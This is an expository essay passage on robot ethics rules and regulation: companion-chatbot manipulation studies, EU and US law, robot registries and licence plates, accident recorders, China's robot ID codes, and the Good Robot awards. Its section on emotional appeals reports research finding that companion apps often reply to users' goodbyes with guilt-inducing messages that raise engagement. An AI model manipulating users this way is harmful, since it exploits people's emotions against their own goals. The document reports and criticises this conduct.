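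Prescott's examples support Bryson here, even though he is criticising the rule she helped write. If people bond with robots they know are machines, a therapist probably does not need to lie to them. Researchers could test this directly by giving similar patients the same robot, regularly reminding only half of them that it has no feelings, and comparing the two groups' loneliness after some months. People with dementia would be the hardest case, because they may forget each reminder and repeating it could upset them.

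### Experiments on emotional appeals

There is still little research on manipulation by physical robots. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on social robots in healthcare, education and the home. The concerns it collected include lying, manipulation and tricking users into treating a robot as human, but only one of the papers was mainly about manipulation.

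The evidence is better for companion chatbots, which make similar appeals without a body. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 occasions when users said goodbye to one of six popular companion apps. In about two out of five cases, the app answered with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. In the researchers' subsequent experiments with 3,300 American adults, a chatbot's manipulative replies to a goodbye increased engagement afterward by up to 14 times compared with neutral replies. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

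The increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because people normally send few messages after saying goodbye, and staying a little longer in a chat is a small harm. A robot that stood in the doorway might have a stronger effect or just annoy people, and we cannot tell which from the experiments. Still, the results support Keay's decision to drop "vulnerable", since the tactics worked on ordinary adults. They also suggest that "robots should not lie" is the wrong test for this kind of manipulation, because "You're leaving already?" is not a lie and people who use a companion app generally know that it is software. The 2016 ban on exploiting an illusion fits the case better, if it covers everyone.

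### Binding rules

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Since August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. These rules can apply to a robot that runs on AI, but a goodbye that makes the user feel guilty would probably not be harmful enough to be banned.

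California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not one. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. The law defines chatbots broadly enough that it might cover a talking companion robot. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that individuals can sue under SB 243 themselves. More state laws may follow. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August and warned of a confusing patchwork.

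In a 2023 article, Keay cited a blog post from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, as a sign that the agency would crack down on deception by AI and robots. In the post, *The Luring Test*, FTC lawyer Atleson warned companies that manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it makes people act against their own goals. Atleson also wrote that people should know whether they are talking to a person or a machine, and whether an AI product is steering them towards something for commercial reasons. This matches Keay's concern that robots could become very effective advertisements.

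The post is no longer official guidance. Gizmodo reported that the FTC deleted more than 300 posts from its website in March 2025, most of them published while Lina Khan led the agency. Atleson's was very probably one of them. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* describes a separate, later deletion of AI-related posts from Khan's tenure, which the agency did not explain. A copy of Atleson's post remains on a New York University website.

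Deleting the post did not change the law, because the post only explained how the agency's staff interpreted the existing ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that AI products are not exempt from that ban. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the proposal is not final, and that deception includes omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company that sold a home robot without mentioning its remote operators could therefore already be breaking American law, even if it never said that the robot worked alone.

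## Finding the responsible person and putting the laws into practice

People need to know which company is responsible for a robot before they can hold that company to the first four laws, and the fifth law is meant to let them find out. Boden and colleagues thought all their other rules implicitly depended on it, since responsibility for a robot always lies with a human.

Finding the responsible person involves three tasks: telling one robot apart from the others, finding its owner or operator, and deciding who is legally liable. Even the first can be hard. In her essay for Arm, Keay pointed out that a hospital or supermarket may run several robots from different makers with no distinguishing marks, so a person who wants to report an accident cannot say which robot caused it.

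Keay's later wordings mix these tasks. Her heading in both 2020 and 2023, "Robots should be identifiable", covers only the first. In the Arm essay she credited the EPSRC with a principle that robots should always be identifiable, although the British rule is about linking a person to the robot. In Robohub in 2023, she wrote that people should be able to know the "owner and/or operator" of any robot they interact with, even one they only share a sidewalk with. This is more specific than "who is responsible", but it leaves out the manufacturer, who may be at fault.

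### From a car register to a licence plate

The idea of a robot registry comes from the British commentary. Boden and colleagues noted that the UK keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but doesn't require people to register as the owner of a dog or cat. They thought robots should be treated like cars, since people would want to stop a robot that was causing harm and might also want compensation. The register could cover every robot, or only those whose ownership is not obvious, such as a robot that roams outside a house or works in a school. As an alternative, they suggested a searchable online licence for each robot, naming its maker and the person who acquired it. Under their fourth rule, they had asked whether all robots should have visible bar-codes.

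In her 2020 Robohub article, Keay turned these suggestions into a demand that every robot in a public space carry a licence plate identifying both the robot and the organisation responsible for it. She thought governments could introduce this immediately, because nearly all vehicles already carry a visible number.

### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

If a delivery robot knocks a man over, breaks his wrist and drives on, a passer-by can note the number on its plate. The man can then use the register to find out which company operates the robot and where to send his claim. The city can also find out whom to call if the rest of the fleet is dangerous. Boden and colleagues claimed only that a register would give an aggrieved person "a place to start".

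Nobody can tell from the number whether the robot was steering itself or an employee was steering it from an office, whether its brakes were worn, or whether its software had changed the night before. To find out, somebody needs a record of what the robot sensed and did.

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, propose that every robot carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data, the commands its control system sent to its motors and the high-level decisions of its AI, all with the time and date. Because storage is limited, new data would overwrite old. An aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, but a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. With so short a recording, a delivery robot that failed to notice a collision and kept going could soon erase the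 evidence.

The investigators would then use why-because analysis. They list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but did not. For each suspected cause, they ask whether the accident would have happened without it, and they record the answers in a graph of causes.

Winfield and colleagues analyse an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls, and her care robot does not raise the alarm. The investigators find that the robot did not cause the fall. It failed to call for help because it had lost its wireless connection to the sensors in her flat, and a cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged its own sensors. The retirement complex had told the cleaner to disinfect the robot. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but the bracelet would not have helped, because it used the same connection. The robot had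 noticed the fault and asked aloud for help, probably speaking to Rose, who did not understand the problem. One recommendation is that the robot should send such requests to an engineer over a backup connection.

An investigation of the delivery robot might find a similar mix of causes. Perhaps the camera captured the man in time, but the software classified him as a lamp post. A remote supervisor may have received a warning while watching five other robots. The operator may have bought the software and the robot from different companies, and the restaurant may have overloaded the robot, so that it stopped too slowly.

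Even a perfect graph of these causes would not determine who should pay. A court would have to decide whether the software met a reasonable standard, whether the operator gave the supervisor too much to watch, and whether the restaurant knew the weight limit. Boden and colleagues expected liability to be shared in cases like this and thought existing legal rules could allocate it, perhaps with clarification or compulsory insurance. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they did not fully control. The remote supervisor is an obvious candidate for such blame, and a register that lists only the operator would not correct this.

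Accident investigation and lawsuits also have different purposes. Aviation investigators try to prevent the next accident, and the information they collect in major investigations may not be used to punish people or pursue legal claims. This makes witnesses more willing to talk. If robot investigators adopted the same rule, the injured man would need another way to get the evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to keep witness interviews confidential but let a court see the robot's recordings.

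In 2020, no agency specialised in investigating accidents with social robots, by which Winfield and colleagues mean robots that work among people. Accident data were so poor that they knew of only one case of a shopping-mall security robot bruising a child, and only because the national press had reported it. They wrote that until regulators set up investigation branches, the only recourse in many settings would be to contact the manufacturer. They therefore wanted robots to be clearly labelled with their make and model and the manufacturer's contact details.

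### Codes for robots in China

China has the nearest thing to a national robot registry, which so far covers humanoids. In May 2026 a standards committee under the industry ministry launched a platform that gives each robot a 29-character code. According to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), two characters identify the country, four the company, six the model and seventeen the individual robot. By early June, more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies had codes, according to Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026). Under the accompanying standard, a repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must relink the robot to its code and retest it.

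In November the ministry published a draft rule that would extend codes to all kinds of robots. According to CFi's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site, manufacturers would have to put a permanent code on every robot before it leaves the factory, in human-readable, machine-readable and digital forms, and file it within 20 working days. For robots already sold, manufacturers would file their own serial numbers. The rule is not final. The ministry took comments until 5 December, and IT Home's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026) notes that the national standard on which the codes depend was also still a draft.

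The Chinese code is more like a car's chassis number than its licence plate. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) reports that people who meet a robot on the street can scan its code to see details such as the manufacturer, model and production date. The man with the broken wrist would learn who built the robot, but not necessarily who had sent it down his street. The duties CFi describes in the November draft also fall on manufacturers. Keay's registry would list owners and operators, so the two schemes would work best together.

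Chinese officials do not treat the code as enough to determine liability. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee, told Xinhua that without real-time, trustworthy data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* likewise describes the code as one source of information for deciding who is responsible.

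Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that, under a separate set of Chinese ethical guidelines, robots should carry prominent signs that they are robots and should not imitate people in ways that could cause confusion. Such signs serve Keay's fourth law but would not help anyone trace a robot's owner.

### Cost, privacy and robots at home

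The United States and Europe have no equivalent of the Chinese system, according to The Next Web, but the American aviation regulator, the FAA, has a registry for drones. It also requires most drones to broadcast an identifying number and their location while they fly. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal with a suitable phone app, but only the authorities can match the number to the owner's name.

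That division would also suit robots. Keay proposed "access to database of owners/operators" without specifying who should have it. If anyone could look up any owner, a stalker could photograph a robot in a park and find out where its owner lives. But publishing a delivery company's name would do little harm, and a pedestrian injured by one of its robots needs to know it. A sensible register could show company names to everyone and private owners' names only to the police, a court or an insurer with a claim to settle.

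A plate and a database entry cost little compared with a Spot robot dog, which was priced at $74,500 in 2020. The larger expense is probably keeping the register accurate as robots change owners, and checking that people comply. Even a small fee and a form would be hard to justify for a cheap toy that never leaves a bedroom.

Tracking is more expensive and intrusive. Under an arrangement in San Jose in 2020, Kiwibot's delivery robots reported their positions to the city's transport department in real time, using a data format that Los Angeles had developed for scooters. China's platform goes further, logging each humanoid's maintenance, working environment, joint wear and battery condition, according to The Next Web. Some of this data would help an investigator, but similar logs from a home robot could show when a family was in and what it used the robot for.

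In 2020 Keay proposed licence plates for robots in public spaces, but her 2023 wording, "any robot that we interact with", also covers robots in the home. A visitor rarely needs a registry to work out who owns the robot in a friend's home. For a robot like NEO, a notice when a remote operator connects would be more useful than a plate.

A plate also helps little when somebody has hijacked the robot, because the number identifies the owner, who may be another victim. Keay suggested that a registry could track hacked robots, but a hacker who controls a robot may also be able to falsify the position it reports.

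### The other four proposals

Keay first presented the registry alongside four other proposals at an Arm developers' event in October 2020. Her two Robohub articles describe each proposal in about a line.

One is algorithmic transparency through model cards and testing benchmarks. A model card is a short document in which developers state what a trained AI model is for, how they tested it and where it performs badly. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems. A useful card for the delivery robot would include how often its software fails to detect a person in a wheelchair or a child at dusk. A city could ask for those figures before allowing the robots on its pavements.

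Keay also wants independent ethical review boards "as in biotech industry". A board could examine a plan to test care robots on patients with dementia before the trial began, while the company could still change the plan cheaply. Keay does not specify who would appoint or pay the board, or whether it could stop a product. If companies could choose their own reviewers, they might choose lenient ones.

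The Arm essay gives more detail on the ombudspeople. Keay was campaigning for a global network of them that would hear complaints from ordinary people, collect evidence of how companies use and misuse technology, spread good practice and hold people to account under local rules. The network could partly make up for the shortage of accident data that Winfield and colleagues describe. It could also notice when the same robot had caused trouble in several countries, which no single complainant would know. But an ombudsperson with no power to demand documents would depend on the company's goodwill.

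The last proposal is to reward good robots with design awards and case studies. Keay argued that standards and certification take a long time to do properly, while awards can start a discussion immediately.

Keay applied her test of "calls to action and accountability metrics" to Arm's own AI manifesto. She gave it some credit for its calls to action, then asked what metrics would show the results. Her five proposals deserve the same judgement. Somebody could act on all of them, which makes them better than many lists of values, but none has a target, a deadline or an organisation that has agreed to carry it out.

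Most of them would not be hard to measure. A city could count how many robots on its streets have readable plates, and how often a caller reaches the operator within a day. An ombudsperson could publish the number of complaints received and resolved, and a review board could report how many projects it had changed or stopped.

In a 2023 article, Keay dismissed most other guides as "ethical hand wringing" because they ignored who would be responsible and how to make progress. Yet her own list of proposals had barely changed since 2020, and the awards were the only one she could show in action. The article reported no progress on a registry, a review board or an ombudsperson, and said, as in 2020, that certification schemes were "under preparation".

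### The "Good Robot" awards

Silicon Valley Robotics announced its first "Good Robot" awards in December 2020. Robohub's *Celebrating the good robots!* (2020) lists 52 winners, counting the sensor maker SICK twice. The winners included Robohub itself and Eve, a humanoid from Halodi, which later renamed itself 1X. Thirteen awards went to individuals, including Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, researchers known for exposing bias in AI systems.

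Keay had written that the awards considered responsible design as well as innovation and commercial success. In the announcement, the association praised socially useful work, such as robots that weed fields without pesticides, and diversity in company leadership. But the only measurable criterion it gave was the $1 million in revenue required for the commercialisation award. It did not mention the five laws or explain how it had judged responsible design. Readers cannot tell whether a judge asked what data a winning robot collected, or whether a bystander could find out who operated it.

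The awards' name may have been chosen late. In September, while entries were open, Keay called them the "Industry Innovation and Commercialization Awards", though she added that companies that build good robots deserved recognition. If applicants thought they were entering a business prize, that would help explain why the results resemble those of one.

Cruise, which ran driverless cars in San Francisco, was one of the eleven companies in the visionary category. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect that she was underneath, and it then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

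The next day, Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees had tried to show officials a video of the crash that morning, but the part with the dragging did not play because of technical difficulties. They handed over the full video later that day, but Cruise did not correct its report, even in a further report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement's terms.

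The judges in 2020 could not have known about a crash three years later, but the case shows that a prize for vision reveals little about how a company will behave after an accident. To encourage accountability, the association could ask applicants how they report accidents and who outside the company can see their data. It could also withdraw the award from a winner that misled a regulator.

The Cruise case is also a useful test of the fifth law. Everyone knew whose car it was, so a plate would have added nothing. The company's written account was false even though a recording existed. Investigators needed the recording itself and a legal duty to report honestly, backed by a penalty.

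### Who took up Keay's ideas

The clearest response to Keay's proposals was technology journalist Stacey Higginbotham's column in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Low (2020) reposted it that November in *The Reason National Robot Registries Are Becoming Essential*. Higginbotham wanted companies to record the make, model and purpose of any robot in a public space in national databases, along with a contact for malfunctions. She thought real-time tracking made sense for robots that wander the streets but was probably overkill for floor cleaners.

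Higginbotham began thinking about registries when Spot went on general sale in June 2020. She credited Keay's talk at the Arm event with making her realise that people would also need a way to tell individual robots apart.

Keay's association, Silicon Valley Robotics, had already raised some of the same problems in its 2019 letter to the US standards agency NIST. The letter listed the identification of owners and operators as a concern, along with the lack of processes for testing, auditing and registering robots and for letting the public contest a robot's behaviour. These concerns anticipate the registry, the benchmarks and the ombudspeople. The letter offered help with standards but did not mention the five laws.

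In November 2020 the association said it was putting its policy suggestions together for the incoming White House administration. Keay's 2023 article does not report whether the association submitted them or received an answer. Neither of her Robohub articles on the laws names a company that has adopted them or a government that has acted on the proposals.

The British principles have a longer record of influence, but the credit for it belongs to their authors, not Keay. When Winfield and colleagues argued for labels on robots, they cited the EPSRC's fifth principle, which Winfield had helped write. The Chinese codes are not evidence of Keay's influence either, since The Next Web says they were modelled on China's national identity number for citizens.
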